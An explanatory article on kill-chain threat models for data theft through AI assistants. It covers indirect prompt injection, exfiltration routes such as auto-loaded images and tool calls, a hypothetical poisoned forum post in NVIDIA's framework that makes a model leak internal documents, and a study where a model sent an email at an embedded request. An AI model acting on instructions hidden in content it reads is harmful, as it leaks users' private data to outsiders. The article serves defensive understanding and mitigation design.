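# Kill-chain threat models for data theft through AI assistants

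## How an AI assistant can be made to leak data

In computer security, a kill chain models an attack as ordered stages, any of which a defender may interrupt. The defence company Lockheed Martin published one for network intrusions in 2011, and analysts now apply the idea to data theft through AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. An attacker's text gets into the assistant, the assistant acts on it, and private data goes out to someone not entitled to it. This last step is usually called data exfiltration.

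Because of how AI assistants work, an attacker may be able to steal data just by leaving text where the assistant will read it. The attacker doesn't need the victim's password or a program running on the victim's computer.

### The parts of an assistant

An AI assistant is a product in which a large language model answers a user and can read that user's data or use tools. The model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its predictions depend only on its training and its context window, which is all the text the model processes before it produces its next output.

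Ordinary software around the model fills its context window. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of prompt injection, divides the contents into a system prompt (standing instructions from whoever built the product), the user's message, and data, which may include documents, web pages, stored memories and tool output. Much of the data arrives by retrieval, in which the assistant fetches documents, emails or web pages and adds them to the window. Tools are functions that the model can ask the software to run, such as searching the web, sending a message or executing a command. The result of each call goes back into the window, where the model reads it like everything else.

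A workplace assistant commonly runs with its user's permissions, so it can open whatever that person can open. Microsoft (2025), in an account of its own defences, says that the attacks described here rely on this access.

Suppose an office worker asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's messages. The software fetches twenty emails, including one that contains a confidential contract and one from a stranger. It combines them with the worker's request into a single text and passes that to the model. The stranger did not have to break into anything, since anyone can send an email. If the stranger's message includes a sentence phrased as an order, the model receives it in the same text as the contract and the worker's own request.

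An AI assistant can act on instructions in the emails it reads even when there is no attacker. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, simulated an email client using Phi-3, a small model of that time. The system prompt told the model to summarise emails and never to act on requests inside them. When a friendly email about a team-building event asked the recipient to send back a confirmation, the model issued the call to send it.

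### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is attacker-written text that the model treats as an instruction. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user, who types the text to try to get the product to do something its operator has ruled out. In an indirect injection, the text arrives in content the assistant reads, and the user is the target. The user may never see the text, because attackers can write it in white on a white background or in characters that the screen doesn't display. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that one poisoned page can compromise every user whose assistant retrieves it.

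Crude prompt injections have already appeared in court filings. Smith (2026), in *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection*, describes a self-represented claimant in Connecticut who put white text in his filings telling any AI reviewer to side with him. The trick cost him the right to submit documents electronically. According to the court, its own reading of the documents involved no AI, though the other side's lawyers might well have used it. In Brazil, lawyers put a similar instruction in a petition for the court's AI system, and the system flagged and blocked it.

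A jailbreak is input that makes a model do what its training or operator told it to refuse. People often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, and vendors don't agree on what they mean. *Safeguarding AI against ‘jailbreaks’ and other prompt attacks*, written by Ho for Microsoft, uses "jailbreak" for any direct attack. OWASP, which publishes a widely used ranking of software security risks, lists jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection. Damianakis and Psounis make a more useful distinction, defining a jailbreak by its goal of getting past the model's safety training and an injection by its method of overriding the instructions of an application or a user. By these definitions, a person who talks a model with no system prompt into giving forbidden advice has used a jailbreak without an injection. An email that causes an assistant to forward a file is an injection, but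 perhaps not a jailbreak, since forwarding files is part of the assistant's job.

*The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) separates attacks that defeat a model's refusals from attacks that steer how an assistant uses permissions it already holds. The second kind is especially relevant to data theft. Assistants routinely read mail and include pictures in their answers, so an attack built from these actions may give the model no apparent reason to refuse.

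### Why models do not reliably separate instructions from data

SQL injection is a similar problem in older software, and programmers have largely solved it. An attacker types a fragment of database code into a web form, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the user's input separately, so the database engine can never read the input as a command.

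The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* on 8 December 2025. In it, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, warned that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be. A database handles commands and stored values through separate mechanisms, but a language model has only one, which predicts the next token from all the text so far. Inside a model, he wrote, "there is only ever 'next token'". He added that teaching a model to rank "instructions" above "data" imposes those concepts on a technology that lacks them.

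*Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) explains that every token in the context window passes through the same attention mechanism, which determines how much each token bears on the others. Developers mark off outside text with delimiters and labels, and train models to respect them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such measures useful engineering that creates no hard security boundary. The labels are themselves text in the window, and the model's respect for them is a learned tendency.

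Zverev and colleagues measured that tendency with 9,160 test cases, each containing a task, some data and an unrelated question whose answer includes a specific word. In one case the task is to judge the mood of a business report, and the unrelated question asks what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the output, the model answered the question. They ran each case twice, once with the question among the instructions, where the model should answer it, and once with it among the data, where the model should only analyse it. Among the cases where the word appeared in the first run, the separation score is the share where it did not appear in the second, so a perfect model scores 1. No model they tested achieved high separation, and the usual remedies either helped little or made the models less useful. Those models are now old and their scores are out of date, but the test still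 makes clear what "separation" would mean.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) argues that a model cannot keep instructions and data apart as long as it turns both into numbers in the same way. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, a statistical distance between the internal signals of instructions and of user text rose from about 0.61 at the input to 0.91 at the eighth layer, then fell through the later layers that were measured. This fits the paper's argument, but the test covered only one small model and 300 samples of each kind. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the numerical representation of data so that it enters the network in a different form from instructions, and models changed in this way score better on separation. LLMON trains models to execute only those instructions that an explicit call names. Neither method guarantees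 separation as a parameterised query does.

Training has meanwhile made injection much harder. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, reports that the model withstood 99.79% of indirect injection attempts in an internal automated test, up from 96.23%. In an outside test by the security firm Gray Swan, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, against 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did better still on a Gray Swan test, with 2.0% after 15 attempts, and gave way in none of 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder, in *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. (The two Gray Swan figures may rest on different sets of attacks, so they don't rank the models.)

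These are large gains, and a year on they make the NCSC's warning look less dire in practice, but they don't refute it. A failure rate of 0.21% is about one in 480. If an attacker sent a thousand emails, each with that chance of success and independent of the others, the chance of at least one success would be about 88%. Attackers can also keep rewording their attacks. Damianakis and Psounis estimate that there are around 10^250 possible 50-token texts, and their October 2026 survey describes the problem as "not solvable, only containable".

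### The confused deputy

The NCSC statement suggests that the confused deputy is a better comparison than SQL injection. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate rights on their behalf. The name comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare had a compiler that kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the staff gave it permission to write files there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

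Hardy argued that the compiler acted for two parties, held some authority from each, and could not keep the two sets of authority apart. He proposed using capabilities, tokens that each identify a file and grant the right to write to it. The user would then have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could not have given it one for the billing file without holding that capability.

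In the email example, the assistant plays the compiler's role because it holds the office worker's rights while the stranger supplies the request. But Hardy's fix depends on the compiler's code handling its two masters' requests in separate places, and a model receives everyone's requests in one stream. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises developers to limit what it can do. He passes on a simple rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's.

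### How the data gets out

Confusion alone doesn't hand anything to the attacker. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three conditions that together make theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and some means of communicating with the outside. An email assistant has the first two by its nature. For the third, Microsoft and McHugh between them list these routes:

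- **Links:** the assistant's answer contains a link with the data packed into its address, and the data leaves when the user clicks.
- **Automatically loaded images:** the answer contains an image on an outside server, and the user's browser sends the data as part of the request for the picture.
- **Tool calls:** the assistant writes the data somewhere the attacker can read it, such as a public code repository.
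- **Messages:** the assistant emails the data to the attacker or posts it in a public comment.
- **Covert signals:** the attacker learns one bit at a time from whether the assistant takes some observable action.

Images are an important way to leak data because they allow zero-click attacks, which need no action from the victim beyond normal use of the product. *EchoLeak* (2025) documents such an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot.

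### Threat models and stages

A threat model states who the attacker is, what they can do, what they want and what route they take. For the email assistant, the attacker might be an outsider who knows the worker's address and can send mail, but cannot log in, see the assistant's answers or inspect the model. They want the contract, and their route runs from the inbox through retrieval into the context window and out through an image. In their survey, Damianakis and Psounis assume a similar outsider, who knows roughly what kind of product the target is but not the exact text of its system prompt.

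Writing this down settles arguments about defenses. A filter on what users type does nothing against this attacker, who never types anything into the assistant, and neither does a stronger login.

Each stage of the attack faces a different control. The mail system might catch the message before it arrives. The model might ignore the injected instruction. Access rules might keep the contract out of the assistant's reach, and the application might refuse to load images from unknown servers. The theft succeeds only if all of these controls fail, so a company that cannot guarantee the model's behaviour can still prevent the loss. Microsoft says it designs its products on the assumption that some injections will succeed.

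Stages also let analysts compare attacks that look nothing alike, by asking how far each one got and which control should have stopped it. However, Brodt and colleagues, whose model has seven stages, warn that attackers may skip stages, merge them or run several at once. They offer the chain as "a tool for structured thinking, not a rigid taxonomy".

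## The intrusion kill chain of 2011 and the attacks behind it

Security analysts were dividing attacks into stages long before AI assistants were in use. The best-known version comes from *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, which Lockheed Martin employees Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin wrote and the company published in 2011. The paper deals with advanced persistent threats, well-funded and well-trained groups that spend years trying to steal military, government or commercial secrets.

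In 2005, British and American security agencies warned about one of these groups' methods, an email written to fool a particular person and carrying a malicious program. Firewalls and antivirus software failed to catch such emails. Hutchins and colleagues thought the usual response was wrong to start only after a break-in and to treat the break-in as the result of a fixable flaw. Fixing one flaw doesn't help much against a group that will come back and exploit another.

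### Seven stages, borrowed from the military

US military doctrine divides an attack into six steps: find the target, fix its location, track it, choose a suitable weapon, engage it and assess the effects. The doctrine calls this a chain because a failure at any step interrupts the whole process. Hutchins and colleagues applied the idea to computer intrusions, treating the intruder as the attacker and looking for steps where a defender could cause a failure. Researchers studying roadside bombs had already used a chain this way, following the attack from the bombers' funding to the explosion. *Breaking the cyber kill chain by modelling* describes an earlier model of computer attacks by McQueen and colleagues, who used its five stages (reconnaissance, breach, penetration, escalation and damage) to look for the weakest links in an attacker's path.

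The intrusion kill chain has seven stages:

1. Reconnaissance. The intruder researches and picks targets, for example by collecting email addresses from conference websites.
2. Weaponization. The intruder joins an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw, to a program that gives an outsider control of a computer. An automated tool usually packs the two into an innocent-looking file such as a PDF.
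3. Delivery. The file travels to the victim. From 2004 to 2010, Lockheed's incident response team mostly saw email attachments, websites and USB sticks.
4. Exploitation. The intruder's code runs, usually because of a flaw in an application or operating system. Sometimes the intruder simply tricks the user into running it.
5. Installation. The code puts a backdoor on the machine so that the intruder can keep coming back.
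6. Command and control. The machine contacts a server on the internet, and the intruder gets what the paper calls "hands on the keyboard" access.
7. Actions on objectives. The intruder does what they came to do, which is typically to collect, encrypt and extract data.

The last stage also includes sabotage and using one machine to reach others. It therefore covers almost everything an intruder does after gaining control, which critics later objected to.

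### Indicators and the table of defences

Hutchins and colleagues use "indicator" for any piece of information that objectively describes an intrusion, and they distinguish three kinds. Atomic indicators, such as an email address or an IP address (the number that identifies a computer on the internet), lose their meaning if broken down further. Analysts calculate computed indicators from incident data. The usual example is a hash, a short code derived from a file's contents, which lets a scanner recognise an identical copy. Behavioural indicators combine the other two to describe how an intruder works, such as by using a backdoor that contacts a certain address at a certain rate until the intruder replaces it with a second program.

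An analyst who finds an indicator loads it into the company's detection tools. Investigating a match often turns up more indicators, which are then loaded too. Analysts need to choose indicators carefully, since a bad one can lead them to investigate harmless activity.

The paper then matches each stage to defences, using six verbs from US military doctrine on information operations:

| Stage | Detect | Deny | Disrupt | Degrade | Deceive | Destroy |
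|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Web analytics | Firewall rules | – | – | – | – |
| Weaponization | Network intrusion detection | Network intrusion prevention | – | – | – | – |
| Delivery | Vigilant user | Proxy filter | Antivirus scan in transit | Queuing | – | – |
| Exploitation | Intrusion detection on the computer | Patch | Data execution prevention | – | – | – |
| Installation | Intrusion detection on the computer | "Chroot" jail | Antivirus | – | – | – |
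| Command and control | Network intrusion detection | Firewall rules | Network intrusion prevention | Tarpit | DNS redirect | – |
| Actions on objectives | Audit log | – | – | Quality of service | Honeypot | – |

In the exploitation row, detection software identifies the exploit, a patch removes the flaw it needs, and data execution prevention stops the exploit after it has started. A chroot jail confines a program to one part of the file system. A tarpit slows the intruder's connections, a DNS redirect sends the backdoor to the wrong server, and a honeypot serves as a decoy.

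The table is meant as an illustration, and 20 of its 42 cells are empty. The "destroy" column is empty, as expected, since a company can rarely destroy an attacker's equipment lawfully. The last row matters more for data theft. It has no entry under "deny" or "disrupt", so a company that relied on this table could record the theft, slow it down or plant false data, but would have to block the attack at an earlier stage.

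### Three emails in March 2009

The paper's main evidence is a series of attacks that Lockheed's incident response team handled. On 3 March 2009 the team noticed a suspicious attachment in an email about an upcoming aerospace conference. The sender used the name of someone who worked for the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. The email went to only five people, all of whom had received similar emails before.

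The attachment was a PDF that exploited a flaw in Adobe Acrobat. Adobe had announced the flaw on 19 February but did not patch it until 10 March, so keeping software up to date would not have helped. Opening the file would have installed a backdoor while showing the victim a harmless form copied from the institute's website. The backdoor would then have reported to the attacker's server through valid web requests.

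The second email came the next day and concerned a missile defence conference. The defenders were able to block it because it reused the first email's sending address, exploit, encryption key and installer. They also recorded the new recipients, the new subject and the new IP address from which the attacker reached the webmail service.

On 23 March an email arrived with the subject "Celebrities Without Makeup", an empty body and a PowerPoint file attached. The file exploited a zero-day, a flaw that neither Microsoft nor the defenders knew about. Microsoft acknowledged the flaw ten days later and released a patch on 12 May, 50 days after the email.

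| Stage | 3 March | 4 March | 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Five recipients, a form from the institute's website | New recipients, another file from the same website | New recipients, a harmless slideshow |
| Weaponization | Simple encryption, first key | Same encryption, same key | Same encryption, new key |
| Delivery | First sender, first IP address | Same sender, second IP address | New sender, **second IP address again** |
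| Exploitation | Known Acrobat flaw | Same flaw | Unknown PowerPoint flaw |
| Installation | Installer and backdoor | Same | Same |
| Command and control | Attacker's server | Same | Same |
| Actions on objectives | Never reached | Never reached | Never reached |

Hutchins and colleagues report that they stopped the later emails on delivery and spotted the third through a small overlap with the first two. They don't say which match alerted them, but the only specific detail the third email shared with an earlier one at the delivery stage was the second IP address. The team had learned that address by studying an email it had already blocked. Many companies would have simply deleted that email. If the third email had got through, the reused backdoor and server would have given the defenders two more chances to stop the attack.

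This is good evidence that the method can work against an exploit nobody has seen before, but much weaker evidence of how often it works. The authors chose the case from their own company's files, it involves one attacker and three emails, and it leaves out any intrusions the team never noticed.

### Does one mitigation break the chain?

The paper claims that "just one mitigation disrupts the chain and the adversary". This follows from the model for a single attempt, if the attacker needs every stage and the mitigation works. An attacker who already has a password can skip several stages, so a defence at one of those stages would not stop them.

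Stopping one attempt also leaves the attacker free to try again. Suppose a company has six controls, each independently stopping half of all attempts. An attempt then gets past all six about 1.6% of the time, so over 100 attempts the chance of at least one success is about 79%. Real controls are rarely independent, since one careless administrator or one overloaded security team can weaken several at once.

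Most of the advice from Hutchins and colleagues is about what to do between attempts, because attackers come back. They illustrate this with an imaginary campaign. In December the defenders block an email at delivery, analyse it, and find a zero-day exploit inside. In March the attacker returns with new packaging and a new delivery route, and both of the defences that worked in December fail. But the exploit is the same, and the defenders are now ready for it. By June they have defences at several consecutive stages. They need many mitigations because, although one is enough to stop each attempt, it isn't always the same one.

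This defence depends on attackers repeating themselves. The paper argues that intruders must reuse tools and infrastructure for an intrusion to be economical, but it gives no cost figures and leaves the modelling of intruders' costs to later research. Its own case partly supports the argument. The attacker used a valuable zero-day exploit to deliver a backdoor that Lockheed had already seen twice. But within three weeks the same attacker had changed the email's sender and subject, the encryption key and the exploit, and a fresh IP address would probably have cost very little. The assumption of reuse is safest for things that take work to build, such as a backdoor, and weakest for addresses and wording. The defender also has to meet the same attacker again, or hear from someone who has.

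### The Target breach, stage by stage

*The Target Data Breach* (Weiss and Miller, 2014) reports that criminals stole about 40 million card numbers and the personal details of up to 70 million customers from the American retailer Target in late 2013. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) applies the kill chain to the theft and gives the fullest stage-by-stage account. The committee's majority staff wrote it from press reports and outside analyses before Target had finished its forensic investigation, so parts of it are educated guesses.

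At the reconnaissance stage, the thieves may have used ordinary web searches to find Target's supplier pages. Files there could have helped them map the company's internal network, and Target could have published less of this information.

Weaponization and delivery took place at a supplier, Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor in Pennsylvania that had remote access to Target's network for billing and project management. At least two months before the breach, the thieves sent Fazio emails carrying malware, probably in a PDF or Office document, and apparently stole its login. Fazio reportedly used a free anti-malware program that did not scan in real time. Target could have required a second login step so that a stolen password alone was not enough, but it rarely asked this of small contractors.

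The staff's exploitation stage covers the malware's activity inside Target. The thieves got into the network on 12 November, tested their malware on a few tills between 15 and 28 November, and had it on most of them by 30 November. It copied card details from the tills' memory, where they were briefly unencrypted. On 30 November the thieves also installed software to carry the data out, and Target's FireEye detection system raised urgent alerts. Target's Symantec antivirus had flagged the same server around 28 November. The security team did not react and had not allowed FireEye to delete malware automatically.

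Under the installation phase, the staff discuss how the thieves got from a billing system to the tills, which nobody outside the investigation could fully explain. The thieves may have used a default account in IT management software. Removing unneeded default accounts would have closed that route, and allowing only approved programs to run would have made the malware harder to install.

For command and control, the staff could say only that the thieves kept a connection open between the internet and the part of the network that held card data. Stricter firewalls might have broken that connection.

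In the last stage, starting on 2 December, the malware sent 11 gigabytes of data over two weeks to outside servers, at least one of them in Russia. The transfers were unencrypted and ran between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m., presumably to blend in with the busy shopping hours. Allowing uploads only to approved destinations could have stopped them. Target learned of the breach on 12 December, when the Justice Department contacted the company, and removed most of the malware on 15 December.

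Hutchins and colleagues were right about reuse here. The till malware was a customised version of a product that criminals could buy for $1,800 to $2,300, and Visa had warned retailers about this type of malware in April and August. Detection also worked, but nobody acted on the alerts, so the chain wasn't broken. The paper's slogan doesn't account for this. Target had also passed an audit against the payment card industry's security standard in September.

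The seven stages also fit the breach awkwardly. The staff had to apply one chain to two companies, with delivery at Fazio and exploitation at Target. They place the malware's recording of card swipes in the fourth stage and the thieves' spread through the network in the fifth, although the spread must have come first.

### What the critics said

Engel (2014), in *Deconstructing The Cyber Kill Chain*, objected that six of the seven stages are about breaking in. Those six may take relatively little time, while the seventh can take months and thousands of small steps. He added that defenders can't do anything about the first three stages, which happen out of their sight, and that the model assumes intruders use malware, though many don't need it. He argued that focusing too much on the chain encourages companies to guard the perimeter and neglect what happens inside it.

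Engel is wrong about the first three stages, or at least overstates his point. Lockheed stopped the third email at delivery. Nobody could watch the attacker do research or prepare the attachments, but the emails carried traces of both. The first two contained documents copied from the institute's website, and all three attachments used the same encryption method. Engel's objection about time is better, and the Target breach supports it. He recommended software that looks for unusual behaviour inside the network, which was his company's business.

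The kill chain fits insider attacks less well. In *Using an Expanded Cyber Kill Chain Model to Increase Attack Resiliency*, Malone (2016) quotes the FBI's Patrick Reidy, who called the model excellent for external attacks but said it "doesn't exactly work for insider threats". An employee who steals files doesn't need to deliver a weapon or install a backdoor, because the company has already given them access. Hutchins and colleagues mention two separate staged models for insiders, so they may never have meant their own to cover insider attacks.

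Malone, who ran simulated attacks professionally, kept the original chain and added two more. The first added chain covers movement inside the network, from internal reconnaissance through internal exploitation, privilege escalation and lateral movement to manipulation of the target. The second expands that last step for attackers who want to tamper with a particular system, such as one that queues bank transfers. He estimated one to two weeks or more for internal reconnaissance, up to three months for studying the target system, and one second for the final act of tampering.

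He also proposed a different test of a defence, which is whether defenders can find and remove an intruder before the intruder reaches the objective. The Target thieves first moved data out 20 days after they got in. FireEye's first alerts about the software they used to move it came about two days earlier, so a team that responded within a day could still have kept the data from leaving.

### ATT&CK and the Unified Kill Chain

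Microsoft points out that the kill chain is linear and that attackers don't always follow every stage. The main alternative is ATT&CK, which MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, began in 2013 for a project on detecting intruders already inside Windows networks. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, ATT&CK is a knowledge base of attackers' behaviour, drawn mainly from public reports of real incidents. A tactic is the attacker's reason for an action, such as getting login details, and a technique is a way of achieving it, such as extracting stored passwords from a computer. Unlike the kill chain's stages, tactics have no fixed order. An intrusion may not include all of them.

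The catalogue gained reconnaissance and resource development as tactics in October 2020 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2020), so it now covers what attackers do before they break in. In April 2026, it replaced "defense evasion" with two tactics, stealth and defense impairment (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). The October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks. Discovery, lateral movement, collection and exfiltration are separate tactics, whereas the Lockheed model puts most of this work in its last stage. Brodt and colleagues' promptware model, written for AI applications, uses several of the same names for its stages.

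MITRE calls ATT&CK and the kill chain complementary, and they do serve different needs. ATT&CK can describe an intruder who skips steps or returns to earlier ones. But it is a list of things attackers might do, so blocking one of them won't necessarily stop the rest.

In 2017 Paul Pols tried to restore the order of an attack's phases by combining the kill chain with ATT&CK. The resulting Unified Kill Chain has 18 phases and comes from his master's thesis at Leiden University, *Modeling Fancy Bear Cyber Attacks*. Fancy Bear is a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence. BSidesLV's conference biography, *Paul Pols*, describes him as a security expert at the Dutch firm Fox-IT and one of the technical leads of its team of ethical hackers.

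The phases run in order from the attacker's preparations to the final objective, inside and outside the victim's network, and a given attack may skip any of them. This makes the model less simple than the original, because a defender can no longer assume that an attack needs every phase and has to work out which ones it depends on. But an analyst of the Target breach could give the move from the billing system to the tills its own phase, where the Senate staff had to file it under installation.

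## NVIDIA's AI Kill Chain and shorter stage models

NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework*, published on 11 September 2025, describes attacks on AI applications in five stages: recon, poison, hijack, persist and impact. A loop called iterate/pivot runs from persist back to poison. Pols used 18 phases to describe attacks on company networks.

Pillar Security's *The AI Kill Chain* argues that attacks on AI applications may need fewer stages because the attacker has less to build. It points out that one prompt, file or web page can cover Lockheed's reconnaissance, weaponization and delivery stages. NVIDIA still has a separate recon stage because attackers often probe a system before they write anything for it to read.

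### The five stages and the loop

During recon, the attacker works out how text they control could reach the model, which tools and open-source libraries the application uses, where its safety filters are and whether it has a memory. They learn much of this by trying inputs and watching for errors. NVIDIA tells defenders to restrict who can use the system, remove technical details from error messages and answers, watch for probing, and train the model to resist attempts to extract sensitive information. This advice helps much less with a product that anyone can buy than with an application limited to a company's staff, because an attacker can study the product from their own account.

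The attacker poisons a system by putting hostile content where the model will later process it. NVIDIA considers indirect injection the greater danger because direct injection usually affects only the attacker's own session. The poison stage also includes tampering with training data and altering images or stickers to mislead a model. Defenders should clean all incoming data, even from internal sources, reword it before the model sees it, and watch for sudden bursts of new content.

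Some products, such as email assistants, have to read content from strangers. For these, NVIDIA's red team, which attacks AI systems before release to find their flaws, suggested in October 2025 treating outside email as a separate source, or letting users choose whether to search their own documents, their organisation's documents or everything.

The hijack happens when the model processes the hostile content and produces what the attacker wants. It may call a tool with the attacker's settings, give false answers, or encode private data in its output. NVIDIA advises defenders to keep attacker-controlled text and sensitive data out of the same context window. It also recommends training models against injection, checking each tool call against the user's request, and inspecting outputs before other software uses them. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026), which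 covers a system for running personal AI agents, has a similar stage called "context manipulation". It takes the other five stages in its chain from ATT&CK, which it says has no equivalent to context manipulation.

An attacker persists by getting hostile content into something the application will read again, such as the history of the current conversation, a user's saved memories, a database that many users share, or the plan of an agent (an assistant that works through a task in several steps). NVIDIA recommends that defenders clean content before saving it, let users see and delete their memories, and recall a memory only when it is relevant to the current request. It also recommends recording where data came from and requiring a person's approval or stricter cleaning for changes to shared data.

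The loop applies to agents. Once an attacker has hijacked one, they can make it poison further data sources, replace its goals, or establish command and control by having it fetch new instructions on every round. The defences are to limit the agent's tools, keep comparing its plans with what the user wanted, keep untrusted data separate in every round, and ask a person before the agent gains access to anything new.

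Impact is the stage at which the model's output changes something outside the model, for example by paying someone, altering a file or sending data out. NVIDIA advises giving each tool a narrow purpose and requiring approvals or automatic checks before sensitive actions. It also advises stripping risky links and scripts from answers and setting a content security policy, which tells the browser which servers a page may load content from.

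Data exfiltration appears under both hijack and impact. The model encodes the data during the hijack, and the data leaves at impact.

### A forum post that steals documents

NVIDIA applies the chain to a hypothetical question-answering system that searches a database of documents. One model turns text into numbers so that software can find passages with similar meanings, a second ranks those passages by relevance, and a large language model writes the answer.

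The attacker begins by reading public documentation and experimenting with the system. They learn that the database holds valuable information they aren't allowed to see, and that the system collects comments from a public developer forum. They also find that the system doesn't remove certain invisible characters, which the model can read, and that the web page may let an answer's formatting carry data out. Following NVIDIA's general advice about error messages would have hidden some of this, but the attacker learned part of it from documentation meant for users.

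Next, the attacker writes a forum post with instructions hidden in invisible characters. A program that gathers new material copies the post into the database. NVIDIA recommends cleaning text from public sources before adding it to the database, running a tool that detects injections, and filtering out invisible characters. The filter would stop this post, but the attacker could try again with visible instructions, which someone reading the forum might notice.

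Later, another user asks a question on the same topic. The search returns the post along with internal documents that this user is allowed to read. The software puts everything into one context window, and the model follows the hidden instructions and encodes the documents in its answer. Access control doesn't prevent this because the system is acting for someone who has access, which makes it a confused deputy.

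NVIDIA proposes processing forum posts and internal documents in two separate calls to the model. The call that reads the post has no confidential text to leak, even if the post completely fools the model. This protection would fail if a third call merged the two results, since the attacker's instructions could survive in the first result and be read alongside content from the internal documents. Keeping the results separate avoids this but gives the user two partial answers.

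The post persists without further work by the attacker, and while it stays in the database, any question that retrieves it can set off the attack again. NVIDIA suggests logging the sources used in each answer so that staff can trace a leak to the post and delete it. NVIDIA's stages put persistence after hijacking, but here the post was persistent as soon as the software stored it, before it had hijacked anything.

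Finally, when the victim's browser displays the answer, it sends a request containing the documents to the attacker's server, so the theft is zero-click. Removing web addresses from the model's output would prevent this, as would a content security policy that blocks requests to unknown servers. The policy doesn't require anyone to recognise the injection. NVIDIA's red team still found this weakness in applications in 2025, two years after the security researcher Johann Rehberger wrote about it. For links that require a click, the team recommends showing the full address first or making the user copy it.

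The attack never uses the iterate/pivot loop, which NVIDIA explains by calling the system a "Level 1" agent. NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security* defines the levels by how much control the model has over what happens next:

- **Level 0:** one request leads to one call to one model.
- **Level 1:** one request leads to several calls in a fixed order.
- **Level 2:** the model can choose between paths at fixed points, but no path leads back to an earlier step.
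- **Level 3:** the model decides freely which tools to use, can revise its plan, and may repeat steps indefinitely.

The forum system always searches, sorts, answers and stops. The hidden instructions can change what the answer contains, but they can't make the model search again, write to another database or fetch new instructions. Many real systems give the model more choice, and NVIDIA puts its own template for company document search at Level 2.

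A fixed order of steps doesn't rule out a loop, however. If the last step always saved the answer in the same database for future users, a hijacked answer could become the next poisoned document. The system would still be at Level 1, because the levels describe how it handles a single request. A defender therefore also needs to check whether the system ever reads its own output.

### AARM: four stages and one checkpoint

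*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, a specification (Errico, February 2026), describes an attack in four stages. In injection, hostile instructions enter content that the agent will process. In hijacking, the agent mistakes them for legitimate ones and changes its plans. In execution, it calls tools with the attacker's settings and the user's credentials. Impact is the resulting theft, payment or damage.

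AARM places its control between hijacking and execution. Errico argues that the first two stages happen inside a model whose reasoning nobody can reliably inspect, while the last happens in outside systems and may be impossible to undo. A tool call is easier to control because it is a structured request that other software can read and refuse.

The specification defines an action as

a = (t, op, p, id, ctx, ts)

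where t is the tool, op the operation, p its parameters, id the identity whose authority the agent is using, ctx the record of the session so far and ts the time. An ordinary permission check leaves out most of ctx. AARM extends this record after every action:

Cₙ = Cₙ₋₁ ∪ {aₙ, oₙ, δₙ}

Here aₙ is the latest action, oₙ is its output, and δₙ holds facts derived from them, such as how sensitive the data was.

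Suppose a user asks an agent for a summary of quarterly sales for the company's leadership. The agent looks up customer records and then tries to email them to a business partner. It has permission for both actions, so a rule that checks each one separately would allow both. An AARM system would detect that the agent had just read personal data and was about to send it outside the company, and could block the email. It can also allow an action, change it, require a person's approval, or hold it until more information is available.

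An optional feature measures how far an action has strayed from the original request r₀:

d = 1 − cosine(embed(r₀), embed(aₙ))

The embed function turns each text into a list of numbers, and the cosine is higher when the two lists are more alike. Errico leaves each company to find its own threshold. The measure seems best at detecting when an agent has switched to another task. If the user asked the agent to email a report and an attacker changed only the recipient, the distance would probably be small, and a rule about recipients would work better.

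Because AARM focuses on actions, the same checkpoint could also stop an agent that goes wrong without an attacker or an injection. Errico describes an agent that, while preparing for a client meeting, reads the client's emails, notices a mention of a competitor's prices, and ends up opening confidential strategy documents.

The same focus would miss NVIDIA's forum attack, in which the model only writes an answer and the browser sends the data away. AARM intercepts tool operations, so it would have nothing suspicious to intercept unless the application treated displaying an answer as an action. A content security policy would stop the theft at impact, a stage Errico considers out of reach. He therefore goes too far in calling the action boundary "the only reliable intervention point".

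AARM's lifecycle also has no stage for persistence. It treats a poisoned memory only as another way for instructions to get in. The checkpoint might block an email that such a memory prompted, but the memory would remain and could prompt another. Errico acknowledges that AARM reduces this threat but doesn't fully prevent it. Companies that use ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot control neither the software nor the machines it runs on, so to use AARM they would need the vendor to let them apply their own rules before each tool call runs.

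Errico leaves it to others to build such a system and measure how much it slows agents down. In April 2026 the software company Vanta donated the specification to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body (Errico, 2026, *Vanta donates AARM to the Cloud Security Alliance*). The alliance's *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM) Working Group* now develops it. The short version 1.0 online (Errico, 2026, *Autonomous Action Runtime Management*) lists eleven kinds of threat and omits the four-stage lifecycle.

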